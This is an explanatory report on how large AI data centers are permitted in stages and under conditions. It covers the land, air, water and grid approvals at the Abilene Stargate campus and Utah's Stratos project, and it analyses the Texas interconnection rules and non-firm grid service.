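# Staged and conditional approval of large AI data centers

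## What has to be approved before a large AI data center can run?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones now serve artificial intelligence, and a single campus can draw as much electricity as a city. Several authorities must approve different parts of such a campus. A city or county decides on the land and buildings, an environmental agency decides on pollution, and a utility and a grid operator decide on electricity. If the chips cross certain borders, a national government also decides on their export.

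Each of these authorities can approve a project all at once or in parts. In *staged approval*, the authority permits one part of a project at a time and makes a new decision before each further part. In *conditional approval*, it gives a permission that takes effect, or stays in force, only if a stated condition is met. A *milestone* is a checkable event on which the next permission depends, such as the completion of a substation. A *gate* is the point at which the project must stop until an authority confirms that the milestone has been reached. Planners and utilities have long used these tools for housing estates, quarries and power stations. The newer idea is to apply them to *compute*, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that companies need to train and run AI models, and to include conditions on the models themselves.

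A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site's power can mean IT power, which is what the computers draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks data centers through satellite images and public filings. Its *Changelog* equates 200 MW of IT power at the campus in Abilene, Texas, with about 300 MW of facility power. A "gigawatt campus" may therefore hold well under a gigawatt of computers. Because chips come in many types, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. On Epoch AI's figures, one H100-equivalent is about two quadrillion simple (8-bit) operations a second.

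The AI developer Anthropic predicted in *Build AI in America* (2025) that it would use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. The company was arguing for faster permits, so it had a reason to stress the need.

### One campus, step by step

The Abilene campus is the best publicly documented of any near this size. It is the flagship of Stargate, the building program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle and other partners. Lancium owns the land and develops the power supply. Crusoe leases part of the land and constructs the buildings. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

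**Land.** Local government decides how the land can be used, usually by looking at whether the use fits the local plan and how it will affect traffic, noise and water. In Abilene, Lancium arrived in 2021 and had its campus annexed into the city with help from the local development agency, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025). Gravel2Gavel's *A Permitting Base Checklist for Data Centers and Power Plants*, a law blog post that uses California as its example, lists zoning clearance, a conditional use permit, site plan review and an environmental impact report under this heading. Hardly any of the eventual money is committed at this point, and the use can still change. Developers first planned the Abilene site as a cryptocurrency mine and switched to AI after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion*, an Associated Press story carried by WTOP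 News (2026).

**The grid.** Connecting a site to the power grid, called *interconnection*, takes a study, an agreement and equipment. The study determines whether the lines and substations can carry the new demand, including when something else on the network fails, and what upgrades the customer must pay for. At Abilene the decision lay with AEP, the local transmission utility, and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid. (Texas has since adopted special rules for any customer of 75 MW or more.) *Abilene Data Center Development*, by the contractor Mortenson, dates the start of the first substation, of 200 MW, to May 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for the AI buildings. By March 2025 the whole 1,200 MW was "fully approved by AEP and ERCOT", according to Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a slide deck filed with the state utility regulator, but work on the 1 GW substation that most of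 this power would pass through had barely begun. The same deck prices a larger class of substation at $155 million each, which gives a rough idea of the cost of this step.

**Air and water.** Drawing power from the grid requires no on-site air permit, but running generators does. In Texas, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality handles these permits and examines the type and quantity of pollution. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe applied around August 2024 to build a 360 MW gas power plant and received approval six days later. Approval appears to have been quick because of the kind of permit. According to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners*, the developers obtained minor permits, which require no environmental study, public notice or comment period, for ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. Crusoe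 describes the turbines as backup, though the permits allow continuous use. One neighbor told Floodlight that she learned of the project only after construction began.

The following year the developers asked for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. This time they needed a major permit, which required environmental review and public comment. The proposed emissions in the pending application include about 760 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's notice, *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*.

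Water was a minor issue at the Abilene data center, by its developer's account. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) describes a sealed cooling loop that takes a million gallons per building from the city supply to fill and about 12,600 gallons a year to maintain. The relevant authorities must still approve the water's supply and disposal.

**Buildings.** City building departments check structure, wiring, plumbing and fire safety, and issue an occupancy certificate at the end. Satellite images show land clearing at Abilene by the end of May 2024, before Crusoe had applied for the gas plant's permit, so work on the site began before every permit was in place. For the third building, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a planned start in March 2025, a planned finish in March 2026 and an estimated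 cost of $292 million. That registration concerns access for disabled people and is not a building permit.

**Chips.** Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025. Shipments within the United States need no export license, so the buyer and the supplier decided the timing. Exporting the same hardware can require the US government's permission.

**Switching on.** The utility energizes the connection, technicians test the equipment, and the operator brings in the computers hall by hall. The old 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings. The larger one took power through its first transformer on December 19, 2025, and was fully live by March 10, 2026, with three of its five main transformers on temporary loan to the job while the permanent ones were on order. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs what followed:

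| Date | Stage | IT power running | H100-equivalents | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Land clearing | none | none | not estimated |
| September 2025 | Building 1 runs | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9bn |
| December 2025 | Building 2 runs | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8bn |
| May 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 run | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6bn |
| September 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 run | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4bn |
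| November 2026 (projected) | Buildings 7 and 8 run | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2bn |

The September 2026 row has the strongest evidence. An Oracle executive told investors on September 10 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, to its customer. Other rows rest partly on overhead images of the site, and Epoch AI pushed its dates back in April 2026 after Oracle wrote that only 200 MW was running. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings started running in late May, but Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, still counted them as offline in June. Even if the dates are off by a month or two, the grid connection was complete before those buildings were running, so the power supply probably did not hold them up in the end.

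Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* reports that by March 2026 the first two buildings on the Abilene campus were being used both for training, which develops a model, and for inference, which uses a finished model to answer requests. Nothing in the public record of the campus shows any authority deciding whether to allow either activity.

### How the money builds up

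The published cost figures differ, mostly because they cover different things. The $292 million for the third building can cover little more than the structure. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked on the deal, a $15 billion joint venture financed the 1.2 GW site, or almost $1.9 billion per building. The Texas Economic Development Corporation (2024) put the cost of the initial phase at $3.4 billion, which is a similar amount per building if that phase means the first two buildings. Crusoe's chief executive has since given a higher figure of $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants.

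The computers add to the cost. Epoch AI's estimate works out at $3.9 billion per finished building, which is far too much for the building alone. Local and company figures are higher. Lancium put the assets in each building at $6 billion, and the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) gives $47 billion for all eight.

A developer has spent perhaps a few hundred million dollars per building by the time the shell is up, around two billion once power and cooling are installed, and four to six billion once the machines are running. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Epoch AI's running total lags behind actual spending because it rises only when a building goes into operation. In late March 2026 it was $7.8 billion, although two more buildings looked complete from the outside and work on the others was under way.

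### What nobody approves

The permits above all concern how the site affects its surroundings through its land use, exhaust, water and load on the grid. According to the state's air notice, the new turbines are meant to supply power for "onsite consumption in data center buildings". That application would be the same whether the buildings mined cryptocurrency, answered customer queries or trained the world's most capable model.

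The Californian checklist also has no entry for a license to train or run AI models, even though California requires many permits. Its section on operation covers air, hazardous materials and stormwater, and its closest entries to computing are information security, data transfer and data broker requirements. Because the checklist covers site permits, it might not include a law that binds an AI company wherever its computers are. But such a law applies to the company or the model, so it leaves nothing for the authorities that approve the site to decide.

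The federal executive order of July 23, 2025, on data center permitting does single out AI use, but it directs agencies to process projects faster if they have more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data.

A data center's tenant can change as easily as its purpose. In March 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped plans to expand at Abilene, and by the end of the month Crusoe had announced two new buildings there for Microsoft, with a 900 MW power plant. As far as the public record shows, this was entirely a commercial decision. The same gap in oversight probably exists in most places, because planning and pollution laws everywhere developed to address physical effects.

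### Forms of condition, and where a gate can stand

An authority that wanted to close the gap, or just manage the power supply better, could choose among a few basic legal forms. A *condition precedent* must be met before a permission takes effect. For example, the developer may not dig until the air agency has issued its permit to construct. A *condition subsequent* ends a permission already in force if a specified event occurs, such as a plant exceeding its emission limit. An *expiry date* ends the permission on a fixed day, or after a fixed time if the developer has not begun work. *Renewal* lets the permission continue after a new decision. California's air districts typically renew their permits to operate every year.

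In practice, these forms differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. If a condition precedent is outstanding, the developer waits and bears the cost. An expiry date ends the approval without any action by the authority. If a site breaches a condition subsequent, it keeps running until somebody detects the breach, proves it and acts. A permit that needs renewal also has an end date, but agencies often let the old permit continue while they consider a timely application, and then delay favors the operator.

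The other choice is whether to require approval before construction, before power flows, or before use. According to Anthropic's report, American developers must generally obtain every approval except interconnection before they build, which makes the grid connection the natural point for a check between construction and use. *Permitting the AI Buildout*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, already calls power availability a "gating issue". A site can also receive part of its power first, as at Abilene, where two buildings ran on the old substation while contractors built the new one. Before use, an operator may need an occupancy certificate and a permit to run its generators, but these approvals concern the building and its exhaust.

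An early approval requirement costs little to enforce, because little has been spent on construction. But the authority also knows least at that stage. Nobody who examined the Abilene plans in 2024 could have tested a model that OpenAI would train there in 2026. An approval requirement before use comes late enough for such a test, but by then each building kept closed is an idle multi-billion-dollar asset.

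Some conditions depend on events outside the permit. Under a power milestone, the next part of a campus must wait until a particular power line, substation or power plant is in service. Under a chip milestone, it must wait for an export license or for proof of where an earlier shipment of chips went. Under a safety milestone, it must wait for the result of a *safety evaluation*, which tests whether an AI model can do, or is inclined to do, things that could cause serious harm.

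Any of these conditions can look sound on paper and still fail. The enforcement problem is that the authority may not check whether the developer has met the condition, or may find a breach and do nothing. The reversal problem is that completed construction, contracts and legal rights accumulate as work goes on, until no one will accept the losses from stopping. The commitment problem is that the authority may later have good reasons to waive its own condition, and a developer who expects the waiver will build as though the condition did not exist.

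## How can land and environmental permits be split into stages?

In April 2026 a company led by the television investor Kevin O'Leary announced a campus in Box Elder County, Utah, with more than seven times the planned power of the one in Abilene. The Stratos project was to cover 40,000 acres near the northern tip of the Great Salt Lake and run on its own gas-fired power plants. KPCW's *MIDA, ‘Shark Tank’ Kevin O’Leary announce new data center project area* (2026) lists about 3 GW in the first phase and 9 GW in all under the development agreement. That total is more than double what Utah now consumes, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah Gov. Cox issues order to protect Great Salt Lake, air quality* (2026). After weeks of protest, Utah's governor said that the project would go ahead in phases.

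### What Utah decided

The first approval covered the whole site at once. Box Elder County has told a court that it learned of the project only in late March, after several landowners had signed contracts with the developer. It also said that the land had no zoning, which limited what the county could regulate, according to Fox 13's *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*.

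On May 4 the three county commissioners unanimously passed two resolutions, which KSL's *O'Leary Digital, Box Elder County press court to dismiss data center foes* describes. One consented to putting the private land into a project area of the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body Utah created in 2007 to support development near military bases. The other was an agreement with MIDA about county services and shared revenue. The project could then bypass the county's zoning and land use rules altogether.

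In late April, Governor Spencer Cox dismissed complaints about the speed of the process. A week later he expressed regret for those remarks and announced a phased approach, according to Knox (2026) in *Cox orders ‘higher bar’ for data centers, says public input ‘absolutely matters’*. Deseret News (2026) reported that five government agencies would have to approve parts of the project before construction of Phase 1 could begin.

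Cox followed this with an executive order on May 29. The order does not mention Stratos or phases, and it requires no new permit when a data center expands, although The Next Web's *A 9-gigawatt data centre outraged a Utah community* describes it as making the Stratos developers apply for new permits at every planned expansion.

The State of Utah's *Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development in Utah* (2026) lists eight principles for state agencies. Agencies are to ensure that water consumption does not increase, avoid affecting areas that already fail air standards, protect electricity customers and give the public a thorough chance to comment. One principle concerns AI, but it only directs agencies to "lead on pro-human AI development in Utah" and sets no test. Knox points out that the order does not bind MIDA, and Cox acknowledged that it gives the agencies no extra authority.

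Utah's order is guidance for the officials who review permits, but Pennsylvania's governor issued a stricter one. It directs the state's environmental department to evaluate a data center's permit application only after the developer has made a legally binding commitment to the state's requirements (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2026).

In practice, then, the stages at Stratos are the permits that Utah law already required:

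| Decision | Who decides | What the decision turns on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | MIDA, with the county's consent | Inclusion of the private land in the project area | County consented on May 4; opponents are suing |
| Water right | State Engineer | Quantity, availability, other users, feasibility, public welfare | Protest period closed; a decision can take 18 months |
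| Air pollution | Division of Air Quality | Projected emissions and how to control them | Needed before construction |
| Drinking water | Division of Drinking Water | Physical separation from water for cooling, firefighting and power | Needed before construction |
| Discharges | Division of Water Quality | Releases into surface water and groundwater | Needed before construction |

A second phase would need further permits for its own generators and discharges, but the order sets no milestone between the phases. For example, it does not require the first phase to have kept to its water forecast before the second can start.

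### What has happened since

Political pressure has so far changed the project more than any permit has. In early June, state senate president Stuart Adams, who also chairs MIDA's board, demanded a much smaller project. O'Leary agreed to halve it (Thurgood, 2026, *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half*) and accepted a list of other conditions (Daily Herald, 2026, *Changing the plan*). By October, the developer was also limiting the first phase to 1.5 GW of generation, half the original figure. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead though debate has* reports that the developer credited the governor's feedback for changes to its plans.

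The Utah project has lost half its land, but its planned power capacity apparently has not changed. A May press release carried by Utah Business (2026) gave the site's capacity as up to about 7.5 GW. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* reports that the application the developer filed in October still describes 7.5 GW, in fifteen blocks of 500 MW, along with eleven clusters of data center buildings.

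The county has had little say since May. In June it halted new data centers for 180 days but exempted Stratos (KSL, *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*). Voters removed two of the three commissioners in the primaries, and their successors inherit the county's decision. One of the two who lost blamed the Stratos vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026, *After data center controversy, the Box Elder County Commission gets two new*). Residents who wanted a referendum are in court, and the case depends partly on whether the county's consent is "irrevocable" under state law (Banta, 2026, *A fight over one word could help decide whether Box Elder voters*).

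The project is now at the water-rights stage. The developer's first application drew nearly 4,000 formal protests. The developer then withdrew it to file a new one, and the protests did not carry over, according to Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project* (2026). Each new application therefore gives opponents another chance to be heard, but they have to file their protests again. The second application drew more than 900 protests by the December 1 deadline, at $15 each, signed by thousands of people. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Protest period over Stratos Project water rights ends, so what happens next?* (2026) reports that the State Engineer will probably hold a hearing, and that anyone can ask the courts to review her decision.

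The two sides broadly agree on how much water the campus would use. The environmental law firm Earthjustice puts it at 986.55 acre-feet a year, or about 880,000 gallons a day, and the developer says it will be under 900,000. They disagree about whether this is more than the ranch on the site has been using. The developer claims the project will consume no new water, but Utah's Division of Wildlife Resources has formally protested that the application appears to enlarge the existing water right.

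### How a conditional use permit works

Local governments elsewhere can attach conditions to a project through a standard tool, the *conditional use permit*, but it depends on zoning, which the Stratos land lacked. A zoning code allows some uses of land *by right*, which means the authority must approve any project that meets the written criteria. Other uses need a conditional use permit, which the authority can refuse or grant with conditions.

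The developer applies for a permit and submits its plans, which officials check against the zoning code and the local plan. A planning board usually holds a public hearing and recommends conditions. The board or the elected commission then decides whether to grant the permit. The developer must keep to the conditions for as long as the permit lasts. The authority can inspect the site and, in serious cases, revoke the permit.

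The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the technology industry, recommends conditional use permits to local governments. Its guide *Establish Conditional Use Permits* warns that many places still allow data centers by right. It suggests that governments require approved plans for water, energy and noise before granting a permit, and apply the same process when an existing data center expands. The expansion rule matters most for staging, because without it the government makes only one decision, even though the permit carries obligations.

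Uinta County, Wyoming, approved a permit of this kind in June 2026 for a data center that Prometheus Hyperscale plans near Evanston. The permit has 15 conditions, according to WyoFile. The company must begin construction within five years, which it can prove by grading 250,000 cubic yards of earth, pouring foundations or putting up a building shell. It must comply with state and federal environmental rules and file its other permits with the county. It must also maintain two county roads and pay for emergency services during construction. Once the site is running, noise at the boundary may not exceed 60 decibels, and the company must make a "commercially reasonable attempt" to reach 50. The county inspects every year and may suspend or revoke the permit for a material violation.

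The five-year limit is a fairly loose expiry date, because moving earth costs little compared with the buildings and computers, and WyoFile mentions no deadline for finishing. Two other conditions produce information too late to affect the decision. Within 90 days of starting operation, the company must analyse how the site disperses heat, and it starts publishing its water use only a year after commissioning. The county can act on a bad result only if the company has also broken a condition.

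The county's attorney told the commissioners that, short of misconduct, "you can't change [it] once it's granted". A company that breaks ground in 2031 would therefore build under terms the county set in 2026. None of the conditions WyoFile describes requires the company to get a new decision to build beyond a certain size.

St. Louis used the same kind of permit for the Armory data center project. The city's *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (April 2026) lists nine areas of "mandatory compliance and commitment" meant to limit the project's demands on city resources, infrastructure and the surrounding community. Uinta County's list, by contrast, mixes firm limits with softer promises, such as hiring Wyoming contractors "when possible".

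### Air permits for construction in phases

Federal air law has specific rules for phased projects. A new plant needs a major permit if it could emit more than a set amount of a regulated pollutant, usually 250 tons a year, or 100 tons for certain kinds of plant. In areas that meet national air standards, the applicant must model the plant's effect on air quality and install the *best available control technology*, which the permitting agency determines case by case, taking cost into account. Stratos would almost certainly need a major permit, since even the much smaller Abilene campus now needs one.

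Under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules, this permit lapses if construction does not begin within 18 months, if it stops for 18 months, or if the developer fails to finish within a reasonable time. The agency can extend the 18 months for good reason. A developer that holds the necessary permits can begin construction without breaking ground, by signing construction contracts that it could not cancel without substantial loss.

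One permit can cover several phases, each with an approved starting date. The time between phases does not count as a stoppage, but each phase must begin within 18 months of its approved date. The agency must review its choice of pollution controls for each independent phase at least 18 months before construction of that phase begins, and it can require the developer to show that the earlier choice is still adequate.

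Suppose Utah issued such a permit with a second phase due to start in January 2031. If construction were on schedule, the agency would have to review the controls for that phase by July 2029, and the developer would have to begin by July 2032 or lose its approval for the phase.

This review under the air rules is closer to real staging than anything in the governor's order, because it specifies what must be decided, who decides it and when. It also lets the standard rise as technology improves. But it covers only pollution controls. If, by 2029, the first phase of Stratos had used twice as much water as forecast, the agency would have no reason under the air rules to hold back the second phase.

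### Cutting one project into pieces

A developer that can get permits in stages has some freedom to choose how to divide the project. The main objection to staging is that nobody may ever examine the project as a whole.

Permit thresholds give developers one reason to keep each part small. If a site is still below the threshold for a major permit, an addition needs that permit only if its own emissions would cross the threshold. Two plants that emit 240 tons each could both need only minor permits, even though they emit 480 tons together. The Environmental Protection Agency guards against this by treating separate changes as one project when they are "substantially related". But it presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated in this sense, and a large campus can easily take longer than that to build.

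The developers at Abilene obtained minor permits first and applied for a major one later, as the project grew. A developer who deliberately split a project's permits would produce the same sequence, and an agency that sees only one application at a time may struggle to tell which has happened.

Regulators can fully review every part of a project and still overlook its total impact. The gas plant at Stratos could raise Utah's carbon emissions by as much as 64%, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. If the plant is split into six equal phases of 1.5 GW, each phase could add about 11% of today's emissions, which is easier to accept than the total. Utah also divides the review by subject, with the air division looking at emissions and the State Engineer at water. MIDA, which oversees the whole site, has no authority over either.

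In the usual approach, an authority first studies the campus at its largest planned size and sets limits on its total water use and emissions. It then approves one phase at a time, and each applicant must show that the new phase fits within the limits and that the earlier ones performed as forecast.

New York has begun a broader version of the first step. In July 2026 its governor paused discretionary state environmental permits for building or expanding data centers until officials complete a generic environmental impact statement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). A generic statement studies a whole class of projects instead of a single site. The pause delays sound projects along with bad ones.

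The Stratos water application also puts the total in front of one official, since it describes the finished campus, but it is for the full water right at once. The ecologist Ben Abbott, who runs the nonprofit Grow the Flow, told KSL that the plan implies a ratio of water to power "10 to 100 times better" than today's best plants. The developer's figure comes to about five gallons per megawatt-hour at full output. A working first phase would show whether that is achievable, and the developer has promised to publish its withdrawals every year. If Utah water law allows it, it would make sense to review the water needs of all 7.5 GW now but grant only enough for the first 1.5 GW, so that the evidence from that phase is available before the rest is decided.

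Reviewing the whole project also has a weakness, because the plan can change. A study of Stratos finished in April would have described twice as much land and a first phase twice as large as in the later plan. The federal Bureau of Land Management approved a solar project on public land near Boulder City, Nevada, where the developer later proposed a data center instead. The bureau allowed the change without a new environmental assessment because it considered the two projects "essentially like" each other. KTNV's *First data center proposed on US public land sparks a small-town fight* reports that the Interior Department's appeals board called them "fundamentally dissimilar" and found that the bureau had probably broken federal environmental law. To reconsider the project, the bureau withdrew its approval before the final ruling.

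## How are grid connections tied to milestones?

A utility usually has to build lines and substations for a large campus before the campus draws much power. If the campus is never built, or is built at half the promised size, other customers pay for the idle equipment. Regulators call this a stranded cost, and Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes avoiding it as one purpose of the new Texas rules. Grid authorities therefore ask for proof that a project is real before they study it. They also hold money from the customer, called *financial security*, until the customer uses the power it requested.

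Texas has the most extreme version of the problem. The demand ERCOT was studying rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in the eleven months to October 2025, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. Tribune News Service reported that requests had reached more than 438 GW by June 2026, with 89% coming from data centers. By August, requests had reached 474 GW. ERCOT's record hourly demand is 91.1 GW. Nobody expects developers to build everything they have requested power for. Some apply at several sites but intend to use only one, and a utility cannot easily tell which one from the applications.

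### What the Texas law asks of a developer

Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, applies to new or expanded connections at sites of 75 MW or more. Moore (2025), in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, expected the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to fill in many of the details. The House committee's version of the bill (Texas Legislature) sets out the main obligations.

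The developer pays at least $100,000 for an initial study of whether the local grid can carry its demand, and pays again if it later requests more capacity. It must show that it controls the site, for example through a deed or a lease. It must also tell the utility whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one, though it can anonymize commercially sensitive details. It must also make a financial commitment, such as security at a set price per megawatt.

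Once a developer has met the financial standard, the utility must preserve the developer's ability to connect and reserve its contracted capacity. The developer gets its security back, in whole or in part, as it meets its *load ramp* milestones, the dates by which it has promised to draw given amounts of power, and then keeps operating for a set period. The argument over the detailed rules has mostly been about how much developers should pay for leaving reserved capacity unused.

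The law also requires large customers that connect to the transmission grid after 2025 to have equipment, installed before they connect, that allows them to be cut off separately in an emergency. Utilities have usually had no way to do this when supply fell so short that they had to cut off customers. If a site has backup generators that can meet at least half its demand, ERCOT can also have the utility order it to run them or reduce its load, but only after ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy in the market. None of these provisions permits a breach of emissions limits.

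The same kinds of evidence help determine which projects count in ERCOT's demand forecasts. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) planned to exclude "phantom" load by asking for either a signed connection agreement or a letter from a utility officer backed by financial commitments, proof of site control and disclosure of duplicates. The forecasts matter even to people who never apply for a connection, because planners use them to decide how many power lines and power plants Texas needs.

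### How the commission softened its rule

The commission published a draft of its interconnection rule (Project 58481) on March 12, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) describes a sequence with payments at each step. Before ERCOT began its study, the developer would have to post security of $50,000 per megawatt and pay a study fee of $100,000, or $300,000 for projects above 250 MW. It would also have to submit a dated schedule for drawing power, studies of the site's soil, water and gas supply, and information on its other permits, including air permits for generators. None of the listed items covers what the computers would be used for.

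The developer would have had to sign a connection agreement within 30 days of the study's completion or lose its request. At that point it would have paid a second $50,000 per megawatt as a non-refundable fee, along with the full cost of the lines and substations that served only its site. It would also have posted further security for upgrades to the wider grid.

If a developer withdrew or missed a milestone by six months, the utility would have deducted its unrecoverable costs from the security and kept 80% of the remainder. A developer that met every deadline would have got back 20% of its security in steps, and the rest only after five years of operation at the contracted demand.

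Developers disliked these terms, and utilities also had a financial reason to want the penalties reduced. A regulated utility earns a return on its *rate base*, roughly the value of what it has invested. The draft would have subtracted the fees and the forfeited security from the rate base, so a utility would have earned less whenever a customer failed.

The commission adopted the final rule on September 18, 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the rule dropped the non-refundable fee and extended the milestone deadlines. *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, adds that every applicant now pays a flat study fee of $100,000, and that a utility does not have to report unused capacity to ERCOT until the project is 24 months behind its overall schedule. The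 utility then has 60 days to settle any unpaid bills from the security, and it returns the balance to the developer.

Because the fee is flat, the charge per megawatt falls as requests get larger, from about $1,333 for a 75 MW site to $100 for a 1 GW campus. Yet the larger request ties up far more grid capacity if no real project is behind it. The commission kept the option to change the fee as it learns what the studies cost.

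The rule still has some force. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting With State Agency Audits* (2026) lists non-refundable payments toward construction, considerable financial security and, eventually, contracts with long-term minimum bills among the standards Texas developers should prepare for. But under the final rule, a developer that misses its schedule by two years gets its deposit back and mainly risks losing its reserved capacity.

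### A 500 MW campus that builds half

Suppose a developer reserves 500 MW, builds 250 MW on time and never builds the rest. Assume that the security is $50,000 per megawatt under both versions of the rule, and that the utility has spent $2.5 million on the unused half and can recover that money only from the security.

| | March 2026 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $0.3m | $0.1m |
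| Non-refundable fee on 500 MW | $25m | none |
| Security held for the unbuilt 250 MW | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| Utility's costs, taken from that security | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Forfeited from the remaining $10m | $8m | none |
| Returned to the developer | $2m | $10m |
| **Total the developer does not get back** | **$35.8m** | **$2.6m** |

Part of the draft's total is the price of connecting. A developer that had asked for only the 250 MW it needed would have paid $12.6 million in fees under the draft and $0.1 million under the final rule. Asking for twice that much would have cost it an extra $23.2 million under the draft, or about $93,000 per unused megawatt. Under the final rule, the extra cost is $2.5 million, or $10,000 per unused megawatt, all of which covers money the utility spent.

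The half that the developer did build also carries $12.5 million of security. The draft would have released $2.5 million of this as the campus met its milestones and $10 million after five years at contracted demand. A campus running at 250 MW under a 500 MW contract would not meet the demand condition, so the developer would probably have needed to amend the contract before getting the $10 million back.

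These sums are small compared with the cost of the project. At the $19.2 billion per gigawatt that Crusoe's chief executive has cited, the finished half would cost about $4.8 billion, excluding computers. The draft's $23.2 million penalty is about half of one percent of that. The developer's payments for its own substation and lines could easily be larger, since Lancium's price for one big substation was $155 million. But those payments are due after the study, so they do little to discourage a developer from joining the queue.

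The delay may matter more than the money. If the second 250 MW was due in June 2028, the draft's penalty would have applied from December 2028, but under the final rule the utility does not have to report the capacity as unused until June 2030. Until then, ERCOT may have to plan around 250 MW that nobody will use, and a developer that is ready to build may have to wait behind it.

The draft's 75 MW threshold also left a gap, because an existing large site came under the rule again only if it added 75 MW or more. A campus that grew by 74 MW at a time might avoid the process unless the commission counted successive additions together. Air permit thresholds have the same weakness.

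### A condition that had to cover the second load

Senate Bill 6 has separate terms for a data center that would take power directly from an existing power plant next door, because the plant already serves the public and the data center could take its output just when the grid needs it. The plant's owner must give notice of the arrangement. Under the rule the commission later adopted, the commission can approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions. The House committee's version of the bill gave that decision to ERCOT.

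The committee's text lists some possible conditions. The data center may have to reduce its demand during certain events, the plant may have to make its capacity available to the grid, and the plant's owner may be liable for transmission equipment that the arrangement leaves stranded. If the authority made no decision within 180 days, the arrangement would count as approved, so delay would favor the applicant. Conditions without an end date would come up for review at least every five years.

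In July 2026 the commission used this power on a Crusoe project beside a wind farm, requiring full curtailment (cutting all the power the site draws from the grid) within 30 minutes. The commissioners rejected an argument that the wind project's reliability condition, set in an earlier decision, made further curtailment unnecessary. They largely followed the administrative law judge's recommendation, with revisions from their chairman, and reasoned that a second load staying online while the first shut down would defeat the condition's purpose, according to Utility Dive.

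Their reasoning applies to any campus that grows in phases, because a limit on the first phase achieves little if the second can use up whatever the first releases. The gas producer BKV and a trade group for power companies warned that the commission's approach could discourage future projects of this kind. The commission's staff replied that neither had standing in the case, and the final order did not address their argument.

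### Power before the grid is ready

The arrangements described so far make the developer wait for a study, and often for construction. Some grid operators now let customers start sooner with *non-firm service*, which the operator may cut off when the system is short of capacity. Under *firm service*, the operator plans to supply the customer at all times, including when demand peaks. A line that is too small for a campus on the hottest afternoon of the year may have plenty of room in most other hours, so a customer that accepts interruptions can often connect before the upgrades are finished.

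The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, offers Conditional High Impact Large Load Service. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes it as a non-firm bridge of up to seven years. The milestone is the grid upgrade, and the customer has only non-firm service until it is complete. If the upgrade took more than seven years, SPP would need another basis for supplying a campus that might have cost billions, since it seems very unlikely that anyone would simply switch it off.

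PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for a region that runs from Chicago to the East Coast, has proposed a similar interim service and two longer-term options in which the customer contracts for a set amount of firm or non-firm demand. Customers on these services would have to show that they can reduce their electricity use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend a customer's service for 120 days after the first failure and end it after the second.

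PJM's five-minute deadline is one-sixth as long as the one in the Crusoe order. A site could meet either deadline by shutting down computers or switching to batteries or generators, but it would probably have to do so automatically to meet PJM's. The suspension also looks like a serious penalty, because a campus with no other source of power would lose about a third of a year's output during 120 days offline, which would matter to a lender.

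Texas has a similar route in its new study process. In June 2026 the commission agreed that ERCOT should study projects of 75 MW or more in batches, because the old project-by-project method had become "lengthy and repetitive", according to Utility Dive. Applicants must show that they have land and financing. Large customers can also connect if they accept that ERCOT may cut their demand when local lines are overloaded (American Public Power Association, 2026). ERCOT was due to sort the applicants for the first batch in August, but the governor paused the process that month for an audit.

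Whether a non-firm connection is worthwhile for the developer depends on how often power is interrupted. A campus that shuts down for 100 hours a year loses about 1% of its running time, while one that waits two years for a firm connection can't run at all in that time. But the 100-hour estimate may prove too low after the developer has spent the money. Each new non-firm customer on the same lines can also make interruptions more frequent for the others.

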